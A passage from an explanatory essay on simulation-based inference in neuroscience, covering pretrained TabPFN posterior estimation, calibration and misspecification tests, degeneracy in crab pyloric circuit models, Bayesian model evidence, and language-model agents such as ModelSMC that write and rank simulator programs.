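Vetter and colleagues then combined TabPFN with a sequential method and applied it to ten real recordings from the Allen database, using the same eight-parameter Hodgkin–Huxley model as in 2020. With 10,000 simulations per recording, the fitted model closely matched the recordings, and the method needed about a tenth as many simulations as the comparable trained network to predict them equally well. That is also a tenth of the essay's figure of 100,000, but the sequential method has to start afresh for each recording. Fitting ten recordings therefore takes as many simulations as training one amortized network,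 which could then handle thousands.

A similar caution applies to a 31-parameter model of a small nerve circuit in a crab. About 99 percent of the settings drawn from its prior produce implausible activity. Gonçalves and colleagues used 18 million simulations for it in 2020, and Vetter and colleagues used 50,000. But the older network was amortized, meaning it can be applied to new recordings without retraining, while the newer method targets one recording. It is fairer to compare the newer method with the best earlier sequential method, which needed 150,000 simulations, and that threefold reduction is still useful.

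TabPFN works best with no more than about 10,000 rows and 500 columns, although Vetter and colleagues can get around the row limit by selecting the simulations most similar to the data. It is slower than a trained flow on each new dataset, and its advantage shrinks when simulations are plentiful.

*Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Pickens, Gohel and Satya, 2026) uses TabPFN only to condense the simulated data into a summary, which a separately trained flow turns into a posterior. This approach matched established methods and sometimes beat them. But the summaries sometimes kept the information about each parameter on its own while losing how the parameters depend on each other. In the bill example, those dependencies are nearly everything the friends have learned.

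*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes reusing a pretrained network in this way as part of a broader trend toward general-purpose inference. For a scientist with little experience in machine learning, not having to choose and train a network may matter as much as the computing time saved.

### Testing a posterior

A network will return a posterior even if it has learned nothing, so researchers need ways to check whether the posterior is accurate.

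The posterior predictive check is the most intuitive test. The researcher draws parameter settings from the posterior, runs the simulator with them and compares the results with the real data. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but a posterior that is far too narrow can still produce a match. For example, someone who insists that all three friends paid 20 euros passes this check because the prices add up to 60, but has overlooked 18 other possibilities.

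Simulation-based calibration tests whether the network's uncertainty is accurate. The researcher draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data from it, and has the network infer a posterior from the data alone. The researcher then takes, say, nine random draws from that posterior and sorts them. The true value can fall below all nine, between two neighbors, or above all nine, which makes ten possible positions. If the posterior is right, the true value is like another draw from it, so over many repetitions each position should come up about a tenth of the time. If the true value falls outside all nine draws too often, the posteriors are too narrow and the network is overconfident, while if it falls in the middle too often, they are too wide.

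Reliable results usually require 1,000 to 10,000 extra simulations. An amortized network can compute the posteriors for all of them almost at once, which is a strong practical reason to use amortization even when there is only one real dataset.

Calibration can miss some errors, however. A network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass, because the test values also come from the prior. The test also checks one parameter at a time, so the separately drawn prices would pass even though they mostly fail to add up to 60. A related test, expected coverage, checks all the parameters together, for instance by measuring how often a region that should contain the true setting 90 percent of the time does contain it. Both tests average over many datasets, so errors in different directions can cancel. Local tests check one particular dataset, but they usually need another trained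 network, which can also be wrong.

Researchers have found overconfidence with these tests. Deistler and colleagues trained five networks on three million simulations of the crab circuit, and each was slightly overconfident. The average of the five posteriors was well calibrated, because the networks make different errors, so their combined posterior is wider than any single one. Vetter and colleagues found slight overconfidence on the Hodgkin–Huxley model when they gave TabPFN 10,000 simulations, but not 1,000 or 100,000.

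An overconfident posterior, one that is too narrow, may lead researchers to rule out a true explanation. This is more dangerous than the unnecessary experiment that may result from a posterior that is too wide.

### When no setting can produce the data

All of the calibration tests use simulated data, so they can show that the network has learned to invert the simulator, but not that the simulator resembles the real system. A network can pass every test and still give nonsense for a real recording.

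Deistler and colleagues illustrate this with the ball. Their simulator includes only weak winds, so the model is misspecified if a strong gust carries a real ball farther than any simulated one. The network may then return almost anything, including a narrow, confident posterior around a wrong angle. It may not return the angle that throws the ball farthest or a very wide posterior that signals uncertainty, though one might expect either.

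This happens because the training loss rewards correct answers only for data that the simulator produces, so nothing constrains the network's output on other data. Kelly and Frazier (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, describe the problem as extrapolation. Older methods that use the likelihood degrade more gracefully. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) points out that, with enough data, they settle on the parameter setting whose predictions are closest to the truth. That setting is also wrong, but it has a clear interpretation.

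The easiest precaution is to check, before any training, whether the real data fall within the range of the simulated data. With many features, this can miss unusual combinations of individually normal values. A more thorough check is to train a network to estimate how probable different data are under the model, then apply it to the real data. *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) offers a formal test of whether the model fits.

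Researchers who detect a mismatch would ideally repair the model. When that isn't possible, they can choose from a growing number of remedies, which differ mainly in the extra information they require.

*MA-SBI* (2026) lists three methods that compare real and simulated data using calibration pairs, which are real observations whose true parameters are known. Such pairs are often unavailable, because scientists mostly use simulation-based inference when they can't measure the parameters. *MA-SBI* instead uses other information recorded alongside the data to estimate how far an observation is outside the simulator's range, and shifts the observation back before passing it to the unchanged network.

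*Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) needs only a collection of real observations without known parameters. It learns the posterior together with a model of the discrepancy between simulation and reality, and it stays amortized. With any such approach, a discrepancy can be hard to distinguish from a change in the parameters because the two can look the same. If every real throw lands two meters farther than expected, the cause could be wind missing from the simulator or a different throwing angle, and the distances alone aren't enough to tell which.

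Kelly and Frazier weight the training toward simulations whose features are close to the observed ones, and use a network designed to tolerate features that the model can't reproduce. On two artificial problems and one real one, their method was more accurate and better calibrated than standard methods, and it matched the data more closely. Three problems is a small test, and because the weighting depends on the observed data, each new experiment presumably requires more training.

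TabPFN may also help a little. In a simple test with bell curves and only 100 simulations, Vetter and colleagues made the prior or the likelihood increasingly wrong. The posteriors from both TabPFN and a trained network got worse, especially with a wrong prior, but TabPFN's posteriors held up over a wider range of errors.

Tomaselli and colleagues instead estimate the parameter setting that brings the model as close as possible to reality, and construct ranges that contain this setting with the stated frequency even if the model is wrong. This is a clean statistical solution, but its usefulness depends on how wrong the model is. If a model of a thrown ball were fitted to a frisbee's distances, the method would find the angle at which the ball comes closest to those distances, though nobody may ever have thrown the frisbee at that angle.

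A poor match can therefore come from either the fit or the model, and it takes extra work to find out which. For one of the 350 potassium channels, Gonçalves and colleagues' flexible model got the start of the current wrong. They bypassed the network and fitted the model's curves directly to the channel's known curves. The match didn't improve, so the problem was the form of the model's equations.

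## When different settings fit the same data

A good match can also leave the parameter values undetermined, because clearly different values may reproduce the data equally well. This is called degeneracy. In the restaurant bill example, 19 combinations of prices give the same total. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data can determine its value. Data can fail to do this for two reasons, which need different remedies.

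Sometimes the measurement depends only on a combination of parameters. The leak current in the Hodgkin–Huxley model is gL(V − EL), so at a single voltage it gives one number for two unknowns. These two settings agree exactly at the resting voltage of −65 millivolts:

| Voltage | Current if gL = 0.3, EL = −54.4 | Current if gL = 0.6, EL = −59.7 |
|---|---|---|
| −65 mV | −3.18 µA/cm² | −3.18 µA/cm² |
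| −64 mV | −2.88 µA/cm² | −2.58 µA/cm² |
| −55 mV | −0.18 µA/cm² | +2.82 µA/cm² |

Repeating the measurement at −65 millivolts would not show which setting is right, even with perfect instruments, but one measurement at −55 millivolts would, because the two currents flow in opposite directions there.

In other cases, the same kind of data could separate the parameters, but there is too little of it or it is too noisy. Suppose the experimenter can only go as far as −64 millivolts, and a typical recording is off by 1 microampere. The difference of 0.3 is then too small to detect in a single recording. Averaging a hundred recordings cuts the typical error to 0.1, which is small enough to tell the settings apart. More of the same data therefore helps here, whereas the first case requires a different kind of measurement.

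Gonçalves and colleagues found both cases in models of visual neurons. For their retinal cell, the posterior narrowed steadily as they supplied more simulated responses. For a cell in the visual cortex, the posterior had several peaks, because different parameter values can describe the same pattern of light and dark, for instance after a rotation by 180 degrees. That ambiguity is harmless, since these settings predict the same responses to every image. But the cause of a wide posterior isn't clear from its width alone. One way to find it is to generate longer and longer artificial recordings and see whether the posterior keeps narrowing.

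### Twenty million stomach circuits

The best-known example of degeneracy is the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. One of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, repeats about every one and a half seconds in lobsters. In each cycle, a pacemaker group that includes two PD neurons fires a burst of spikes, followed by the LP neuron and then the PY neurons. Biologists can find the same neurons in every animal, so they can compare individuals cell by cell.

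Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to three model cells connected by seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, and gave each synapse one of five or six strengths between 0 and 100 nanosiemens. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations, which took several months on a computer cluster.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
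| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Also 15 timing features within the range of real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The lobster ranges came from recordings of 99 animals. The circuits that met both requirements included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses covered the full range of strengths. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of these circuits, and it is also weak in the real animal. In one pair of circuits with nearly the same activity, every conductance that Prinz and colleagues plotted differed at least threefold.

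The lobster ranges are wide, because any cycle between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds counts as a match. So Prinz and colleagues also picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit, and looked for others within 10 percent of each on all 15 features. They found groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits. Even within these groups, most synapses covered the full range of strengths.

Each circuit had to match only six independent numbers, however, all of them about timing. In a regular rhythm, the cycle period, the three burst durations and the two gaps between bursts determine the other nine of the 15 features by simple arithmetic. For example, the share of the cycle that a burst takes up is its duration divided by the period. Requirements on the shape of the spikes might have ruled out many of the 452,516 circuits.

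The 2.2 percent figure isn't the chance that a random circuit works either, because it depends on which synapse strengths Prinz and colleagues tried and which cells they used. They had selected the cells from a database of almost 1.7 million model neurons for behaving like the real cells in isolation.

### How parameters compensate

Prinz and colleagues could vary the synapses but had only 16 ready-made cells to choose from. Varying all 31 conductances on a grid would take more than two billion simulations, even with two values for each. Gonçalves and colleagues instead used their trained network to estimate the posterior over all 31 from a recording of one crab.

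The researchers drew two very different settings from the posterior, both of which reproduced the recorded rhythm, and found a route between them that stayed in regions of high probability. Along this route, the conductances changed a great deal but the rhythm hardly changed. When they left the route in the direction in which the probability fell fastest, the rhythm soon broke down. Modelers call directions that barely affect a model's behavior sloppy and directions that strongly affect it stiff.

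The route suggests that a circuit could drift from one solution to the other without losing its rhythm. Further solutions could still exist in a separate region, and Gonçalves and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to rule out.

Many conductances could take almost any value in the posterior, and most pairs were only weakly correlated. Their values still mattered, because when the group drew each conductance independently from its own posterior range, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm.

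The restaurant bill helps explain how both can be true. With three friends and a known total, the correlation between any two prices is −0.5. With 31 friends it would be about −0.03, almost too small to notice. Yet someone who knew 29 of the prices could work out the exact sum of the other two.

Gonçalves and colleagues did much the same with the circuit. They fixed 29 conductances at values from a working circuit and found that only a narrow range of values for the remaining two kept the rhythm going. Those two were often strongly correlated. Across 500 such circuits, the correlations were strongest between conductances in the same neuron. One such pair is the A-type potassium current, which tends to delay firing, and the h current, which flows into the cell at low voltages and tends to bring firing forward. If both increase, their effects can cancel.

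*Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025) presents a method that first uses spike times to estimate a few combinations of conductances, which measure how excitable a neuron is on different timescales. It then uses these estimates to generate a population of models with different individual conductances.

### The trouble with best fits and averages

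When many settings fit about equally well, which one fits best depends on small accidents, such as noise in the recording or where the search started. Two recordings from the same cell could have very different best fits. A researcher comparing the best fits for healthy and diseased cells might mistake such a difference for an effect of the disease.

The average of several good fits may not be a good fit itself. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) built 2,000 model neurons, each with five randomly chosen conductances. Of these, 164 fired exactly one spike per burst, but a neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

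| Model neuron | Sodium conductance (mS/cm²) | Main potassium conductance (mS/cm²) | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Second example | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Third example | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

A neuron stops after one spike if it has too little sodium current to start a second or too little potassium current to reset the membrane after the first. On a plot of the two conductances, the one-spike neurons form an L along the axes, and their average lies outside the L, where neither conductance is low enough to prevent more spikes. Staying within one standard deviation of the average doesn't reliably give a one-spike neuron either. Golowasch and colleagues tried 500 more neurons from that range, taking correlations into account, and only 28 percent fired a single spike.

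This also affects how biologists should collect data. If they measured sodium in one group of animals and potassium in another, they would learn only that both tend to be low. They would see the L only by measuring both in the same cell.

Averages often work. In the same study, the average of the neurons that fired two spikes per burst also fired two, and the same held for higher numbers. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) reports that the posterior mean accurately recovered the true parameters of 400 simulated retinal cells. Those cells were simulated with the same model used for the fitting, which makes the task easier than fitting real cells. Still, the result suggests that degeneracy isn't inevitable in detailed models of neurons. The mean is a reasonable summary when the posterior is a single compact region, but checking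 this requires knowing the posterior.

### A change of temperature

According to Darth Sahara, the essay on Anthropic's blog gives another reason to keep the whole distribution: settings that fit the data equally well can make different predictions.

Suppose two neurons each need 10 units of inward current to start their next burst. One gets 8 units from channel type X and 2 from type Y, while the other gets 2 from X and 8 from Y. Recordings of the total current would be the same for both. Now suppose that ten degrees of warming increases the current through X by half and triples the current through Y. The first neuron then gets 12 + 6 = 18 units, and the second gets 3 + 24 = 27. A researcher who had kept only one of the two settings would have confidently predicted one of these totals, with no sign that the other was just as likely.

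Real crabs show something similar, but only under extreme conditions. In a lecture at the 27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting in 2018, Eve Marder, who co-wrote the 2004 study, described experiments that changed the temperature, acidity and potassium level around the pyloric circuit. All the animals coped well with large changes, and they differed only when conditions became so extreme that the rhythm collapsed. A single fitted setting may therefore predict the effect of moderate warming well but be badly wrong about the temperature at which the rhythm fails.

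### Do real animals differ this much?

At any moment, a crab has one set of conductances. A wide posterior fitted to its recording reflects uncertainty about which set that is, and doesn't show that other crabs have different conductances.

The simulated circuits can't show this by themselves either, because degeneracy appears in almost any model with many parameters and few requirements. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes much simpler model circuits that were selected because they closely matched burst timing. Across those circuits, seven of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94 percent of the allowed range.

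In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues objected to the conclusions that Prinz and colleagues drew about real circuits. They questioned whether searching a database of models can settle how animals are built, and considered the matter still open. One reason for caution is that the model cells all behaved regularly in isolation, whereas *Probing the Dynamics of Identified Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach* reports that LP neurons isolated from six lobsters typically fired irregularly. Prinz and colleagues themselves thought that some of their successful circuits might have failed with chaotic cells.

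Measurements in animals are better evidence. Golowasch and colleagues measured three potassium conductances in the same type of neuron in 22 crab preparations and found that each varied about three- to fourfold. *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* (Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues, 2009) reports three- to ninefold ranges in mRNA levels in the neurons that drive the crab's heartbeat. This mRNA carries a gene's instructions for making a channel.

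Measurement error probably can't explain all of this. The pyloric circuit has two PD neurons, and *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* compares their mRNA levels for the h current channel. The levels differed three- to fourfold between crabs but matched closely within each crab. Random error would have made the two cells in each crab differ too. mRNA is only an indirect measure of working channels, but *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* cites evidence that conductances correlate well with it.

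Variation in conductances between animals shows degeneracy only if the animals' rhythms are alike. Goaillard and colleagues (2009) measured two synapses, one current and the activity of six channel genes in the same crabs. All varied considerably, and there were strong correlations among them and with features of the circuit's performance. We would expect conductances to be correlated if they compensate for one another. But the link to performance suggests that some of the variation affects the rhythm, and so that the crabs' circuits weren't fully interchangeable.

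The most direct evidence comes from experiments that changed the neurons, because their results don't depend on whether a model of the circuit is correct. Gonçalves and colleagues cite some of these experiments in support of their model. When experimenters made PD and LP neurons produce too much of the A-type potassium channel, the h current rose to compensate. Other groups used a dynamic clamp, in which a computer injects current into a living cell to imitate additional channels, and found that different combinations of synaptic strength and h current produced similar activity.

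Degeneracy therefore seems to be real in these animals, but more modest than in the simulations. Marder put the measured variation in many important parameters at two- to sixfold, whereas synaptic strengths in the 2004 circuits varied about a hundredfold. This may be partly because each simulated circuit had to produce only one rhythm under one set of conditions, while a living crab has to keep its stomach working as the water warms and as levels of neuromodulators, chemicals that alter the properties of neurons and synapses, change. Prinz and colleagues suggested that testing their circuits with neuromodulators could narrow the range of parameters that work.

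## AI agents that write the equations

Fitting finds the missing prices once someone has decided which items are on the bill. The essay on Anthropic's blog takes the problem "one level up", to the list of items. The 60 euros that Ana, Ben and Cleo owe may be for three dishes, or for three dishes and a shared bottle of wine, and each list has its own unknown prices. For a nerve cell, the equivalent is deciding which currents cross the membrane before estimating how strong they are.

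The agent in the essay tests such possibilities in a loop. Suppose a researcher gives it the speed, angle and distance of fifty throws and says they were made outdoors. The agent might propose three models: the windless equation from school physics, the same equation with a steady headwind, and one with air resistance. It writes each as a simulator, finds parameter values, runs it and compares the simulated distances with the measured ones. If the windless model is about right for gentle throws but overestimates the distance of hard ones, air resistance is the likely cause, because it grows with speed. In the next round the agent might drop the headwind and try several forms of air resistance. It continues until revisions no longer help or the computing budget runs out.

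Each candidate needs its own fit, so the whole fitting process runs within a single step of this loop. If every fit took weeks, automated model building would be far too slow.

The comparison also needs a rule for weighing fit against complexity, since extra terms can almost always bring a model closer to the data. A formula with fifty adjustable numbers can pass exactly through fifty throws and still be useless for predicting the fifty-first. Darth Sahara reports that in the essay's version of the loop, explanations that need many additional parameters rank below simple models that agree well with the data. This preference follows from Bayes' rule, so nobody has to add it by hand.

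### How the evidence penalizes complexity

Applied to whole models, Bayes' rule reads

p(M | x) ∝ p(x | M) × p(M)

where M is a model structure and p(M) is its probability before the data come in. The other factor, p(x | M), is the model evidence, the probability of the data averaged over the prior:

p(x | M) = ∫ p(x | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

The probabilities a model gives to all possible results have to add up to 1, so a model that could fit almost any result can't give a high probability to any one of them. Suppose one model spreads its predictions evenly over 10 outcomes and a looser one spreads them over 100. If the outcome that occurs is on both lists, the first model gave it a probability of 1/10 and the second 1/100. Both models fit the outcome, but the evidence for the first is ten times as high, a ratio statisticians call the Bayes factor. If the two models were equally plausible beforehand,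 the first now has a probability of 10/11, or about 91 percent.

The restaurant bill works the same way. With three dishes, 19 of the 125 price combinations add up to 60 euros, so the evidence is 19/125, or 15.2 percent. Adding a bottle of wine that could cost 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 euros raises the number of combinations to 625. Of these, 35 add up to 60 euros, so the evidence falls to 5.6 percent even though there are more ways to get the right total.

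| What is on the bill | Probability of a 60-euro total | Probability of an 80-euro total |
|---|---|---|
| Three dishes | 15.2% | 4.8% |
| Three dishes and a bottle costing 10 to 30 euros | 5.6% | 13.6% |
| Three dishes and a bottle costing 10 to 100 euros | 1.5% | 4.4% |

A total of 60 euros favors the simpler explanation by a factor of 2.7. But 80 euros would be a lot for three dishes, and that total favors the explanation with the bottle by a factor of 2.8. So the evidence doesn't always favor the simpler model. It favors a model with an extra item only when that item makes the model predict the data better.

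The evidence doesn't count parameters either. If a program has a parameter that it never uses, its predictions and its evidence stay the same.

### The trouble with priors

The last two rows of the table have the same items on the bill but assume different ranges of wine prices. For a total of 80 euros, the bottle is the better explanation under the narrower range but a slightly worse one under the wider range. This sensitivity to the assumed range is the main objection to comparing models by their evidence. When a researcher is only fitting parameters, a range that is too wide usually does little harm, because the data narrow it. It still does harm when comparing models, because once a range covers all the values that fit, doubling it halves the evidence, however good the fit is.

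One reply is that the range is part of the explanation. Someone who thinks the wine could have cost anything up to 100 euros makes a vaguer prediction than someone who remembers the wine list. Mishra-Sharma (2026) takes this view in *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference*, which describes a system where a language model writes the priors along with the equations. The system compares programs together with their priors. A range that is too narrow misses values that fit, and one that is too wide gives too much probability to values that don't, so both do worse than a well-chosen range.

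This works only if whoever chooses the range hasn't looked at the data. A friend who reads the total first can propose that each dish cost exactly 20 euros. That explanation gives 60 euros a probability of 100 percent, so it beats every row of the table. An agent in a loop is in a similar position because it revises its candidates after learning how they compared with the observations. Mishra-Sharma sensibly advises anyone testing a specific hypothesis to check that the proposed ranges include it, but that doesn't solve this problem.

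Wahl and colleagues have scientists set the ranges in advance, but a fixed number in the code has no range, so the penalty doesn't apply to it. In their nerve cell task, a candidate program can have up to two extra ion channels with adjustable strengths, and any further channel must use fixed numbers chosen by the language model. After 150 attempts, some of those numbers may match the recordings by chance. Economists face the same problem. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) warns that coding agents make it easy to try many versions of a model but also widen "hidden researcher degrees of freedom", the unreported choices that can make a result look stronger than it is.

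More data is the best remedy when available. One of Mishra-Sharma's tests involves clumps of dark matter inside a galaxy, which slightly distort the image of another galaxy behind it. The simulated galaxies had about 35 clumps on average. With four images, the first round assigned a 96 percent probability to a galaxy with no clumps. Most of the clumps were too small to show up, so the method favored the simplest explanation. With 20 images, that probability fell to 4 percent, and the final estimate rose from 4 ± 2 clumps to 36 ± 10.

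This was a single run, but the reason for the result is general. An overly wide range penalizes a model by a fixed factor once, whereas each new observation tends to multiply the advantage of the model that predicts better. When data are scarce, a preference for the simpler model may only mean that the data are weak, and Mishra-Sharma recommends reading it that way. The same thing happened with simulated epidemics whose true model included an incubation stage. The system chose a model without one in five of ten runs, because the stage delays the curve only a little and there were just ten noisy measurements. Someone with real data would not know the true model and so could not spot the mistake by comparing the two.

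Another option is to score models on data not used to fit them. A model with too many adjustable numbers tends to do badly on such data, and the width of the priors matters less. But if an agent uses the same held-out data every round, it gradually adapts to them too.

### Searching for equations before language models

Researchers automated the choice of structure long before language models could write code. Symbolic regression searches for a whole formula, including its form. A popular version, genetic programming, starts with random formulas and changes them. Mutation might replace the sine in v² sin(2θ)/g with a cosine, while crossover swaps parts between formulas. The method keeps formulas with small errors and usually penalizes long ones. Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published a well-known example in 2009.

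Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz took a more economical approach in 2016, known as sparse identification. The researcher supplies a library of possible terms, and the method looks for a combination that explains how fast each variable changes while setting most coefficients to zero. At a fixed voltage, for example, the Hodgkin–Huxley rule for n can be written as

dn/dt = α − (α + β)n

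Given a library of 1, n, n² and n³, the method should keep the first two terms and drop the others. The method is fast and easy to interpret, but it works only if the library contains the right terms and the variables can be measured. Hodgkin and Huxley could measure the potassium current but not n.

Macke's group had its own method before it turned to language models. *Simultaneous Identification of Models and Parameters of Scientific Simulators* (Schröder and Macke, 2023) extends neural posterior estimation from parameters to model structure. Each training example starts with randomly selected components, such as ion channels, and random parameters, and the network learns to infer both. Schröder and Macke compare the components to molecules and the single symbols in symbolic regression formulas to atoms. The random selection can favor simple models, which adds a preference for simplicity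 in the prior, p(M), to the one already in the evidence.

They first tried this on curves made of up to six components, including two identical straight-line terms. Data can determine only the sum of the two slopes, and the network's posterior reflected this, where a steeper slope for one line went with a shallower slope for the other. The method is amortized, so it is fast on new data, but it can only combine parts that an expert has listed beforehand.

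Language models loosen this restriction because they can write components that no one has listed in advance. Wahl and colleagues note that older methods relied on carefully designed search spaces and mostly produced fairly simple models, while their own system works on programs hundreds of lines long.

### Evolving programs on islands

Many of the newer systems descend from FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in 2024. It evolves programs much as genetic programming evolves formulas, but a language model writes the new versions. FunSearch was made for combinatorics problems, where the programs have no parameters to fit.

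In 2025, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues adapted this approach to models of how people and animals behave. Their system fits each program's parameters by gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps to match the data better. It then scores the fitted program by how probable it makes the validation data, which was held out from the fitting.

FunSearch keeps its programs in separate groups, called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over all of them. To get a new program, it picks an island, selects a few programs based on score and length, and shows them to the language model in order of score. The model then tries to write a better one, which joins the same island. From time to time, FunSearch clears the worst islands and restarts each with a program from a successful island.

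The language model is shown which programs did well, but not how one developed from another. Wahl and colleagues call this a key difference from their own system.

### ModelSMC

ModelSMC, the Tübingen group's system, is named after sequential Monte Carlo, a method that approximates a probability distribution with a population of weighted samples, which in ModelSMC are programs. In the nerve cell task, the starting program is a Hodgkin–Huxley model with only the sodium, potassium and leak currents. The system must add what is missing so that the simulations better match ten recordings from the mouse cortex, summarized by seven features such as the number of spikes.

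The population has 50 programs and goes through 15 rounds. In each round, a program has a 20 percent chance of going to a language model for revision and otherwise stays unchanged, so a run produces about 150 new programs. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in most experiments, receives a description of the task, the code of up to three of the program's ancestors and a written assessment of each. It is told to make only one or two targeted changes, and it returns a complete new program with a short list of its assumptions about what causes what.

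To score the program, ModelSMC runs it 5,000 times with different parameters. It then uses TabPFN, the pretrained network that can estimate parameters from data, in reverse, to estimate how probable the recorded features are for given parameters. Averaging these probabilities over the parameters gives the evidence for each recording. The program's weight is the product of the evidence for all ten recordings, so a program that makes each recording twice as probable as another does gets 1,024 times the weight.

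When a few programs hold nearly all the weight, the system copies them and discards most of the others. A low effective sample size triggers this step. The effective sample size is 1/Σw², where w is each program's share of the total weight. It equals 50 if all 50 programs have equal shares and 1 if a single program has all the weight.

The language model also writes the assessments, each with a diagnosis and up to two suggested fixes. If a program crashes, the assessment includes the error message, so a later version can correct it.

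Wahl and colleagues print part of one line of descent. According to the first assessment, the starting program doesn't use the two slots reserved for new channels. The assessment recommends an M-type current, a slow potassium current that makes a cell fire less as stimulation continues. The language model adds one, and the score apparently gets slightly worse, from about 26 to 28.3 per recording (lower is better). The next assessment proposes an h current for the second slot. It also reports that the M-type channel, which was supposed to be slow, reacts far too quickly during a spike.

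That criticism is correct, but the arithmetic behind it is wrong. The assessment gives the time constant during a spike as 1/277 of its maximum setting, while the formula in the code gives about 1/140. The channel is too fast either way, but the mistake shows why the final ranking should depend on simulations and not on the language model's assessment of its own work.

The weights are approximate. In theory, they should correct for how the feedback changes the language model's probability of writing each program. Nobody can calculate those probabilities, so Wahl and colleagues leave the correction out. They prove that an idealized version of the method converges to the right distribution as the population grows, provided that every model with some posterior probability can be proposed. They can't verify that condition for a real language model. If it doesn't hold, the method converges to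 the best answer among the models that the language model can propose.

The population doesn't seem to produce better individual models. A version that kept revising a single program produced models that scored at least as well on all three of the group's tasks. The reason to keep a population is to compare different explanations, which isn't possible with a single program.

### Comparing programs in pairs

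Mishra-Sharma, who also works at Anthropic but built this system at Boston University, developed a similar method independently. The language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a description of the problem that doesn't name any standard models and writes eight simulators with priors for their parameters. Its instructions are to vary the simulators and include at least one very simple candidate. The system runs each simulator on random parameters and discards any that fail.

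It then estimates Bayes factors without calculating the evidence for either model. For each pair of models, it runs both simulators equally often and trains neural networks to tell which of the two produced a given dataset. In the bill example, if each model simulates a thousand bills, about 152 from the three-dish model come to 60 euros, as do about 56 from the model with a bottle of up to 30 euros. The three-dish model therefore produces 73 percent of these 208 bills. A network that has learned this will give odds of 2.7 to 1 in favor of the three-dish model, which is the Bayes factor.

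Eight candidates make 28 pairs, and the system trains five networks for each pair, so a round requires 140 networks. The results can be circular, with model A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, so the system looks for the set of scores that best agrees with all 28 comparisons. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates, and large populations therefore require a lot of computation.

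Programs with high scores are more likely to become parents in the next round. The language model receives each parent's code and rank, then writes a variation on it. For time series it also receives the direction of the errors, for instance that the predictions are too low at late times. The search ends when one program has more than 90 percent of the probability or after a set number of rounds, usually ten. That percentage applies only to the last eight candidates, so a program can reach 95 percent because the other seven are poor.

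Both systems work with existing data. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) combines a language model with Bayesian experiment design, which helps choose what to measure next.

### What a language model adds

The language model's main advantage over blind search is background knowledge. Random changes to a 200-line program would nearly always break it, and the few programs that still ran would rarely make biological sense. In ten runs of the nerve cell task, ModelSMC's language model wrote an estimated 1,500 programs, of which 1,445 received usable scores. Most added an ion channel that physiologists would recognize.

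Another advantage is that people can read the resulting programs. Those shown by Wahl and colleagues have named currents, units for each quantity and comments on why a channel is included. A physiologist who doubts that a half-activation voltage is realistic can find it in the code and change it. The choice of programming language also matters less. Wahl and colleagues applied ModelSMC to a kidney model written in R, which their version of FunSearch could not handle.

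Readable code can still be wrong. Mishra-Sharma warns that a program may pass the automatic checks while implementing incorrect physics, so someone who knows the field has to review it.

Individual scientists benefit from the same abilities without an automated loop. The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought* describes theoretical neuroscientists who explain a model in conversation and have working code in days instead of months. The scientist still chooses the model's structure, and the agent writes the code.

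### Familiar equations and narrow proposals

The background knowledge that makes the search efficient also limits it. Of the 1,445 programs from the nerve cell task, 75 percent added only an M-type current, and about 98 percent included one in some form. The assessment that first recommended this current described it as "the canonical addition" before the system had tried anything else in that line of descent.

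The M-type current on its own ranked first in nine of the ten runs, and Wahl and colleagues regard the preference for it as a stable conclusion from the data. The result is weakened by the fact that this current competed almost entirely with combinations that also contained it. Hardly any program used a different channel alone. Repeating the search doesn't help if the language model proposes the same kinds of program every time. A better test would be to require some programs without an M-type current, fit them with equal care and compare the scores.

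It is also hard to tell whether a language model has worked out an equation from the data it was given or reproduced it from its training data. A comment in one generated program describes the steepness of the channel's response as standard in the literature. The Hodgkin–Huxley model that Gonçalves and colleagues fitted in 2020 already had a time constant for how the cell adapts, which the starting program lacks. The M-type current provides this adaptation, so the language model may simply have put back a familiar part.

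The kidney task raises the same question. Wahl and colleagues took a model published in 2022 and put a constant in place of its description of how the hormone aldosterone responds to potassium and other conditions. From only 40 measurements, ModelSMC produced equations much like the originals. That is useful for repairing a model, and a remembered equation is often the right one. But it doesn't show that the system could have found the mechanism before anyone published it.

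Mishra-Sharma acknowledges that all the test problems in that study were of a kind the language model would know from its training, and that unfamiliar ones remain to be explored. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by altering the structure of published formulas, so that remembering the originals isn't enough.

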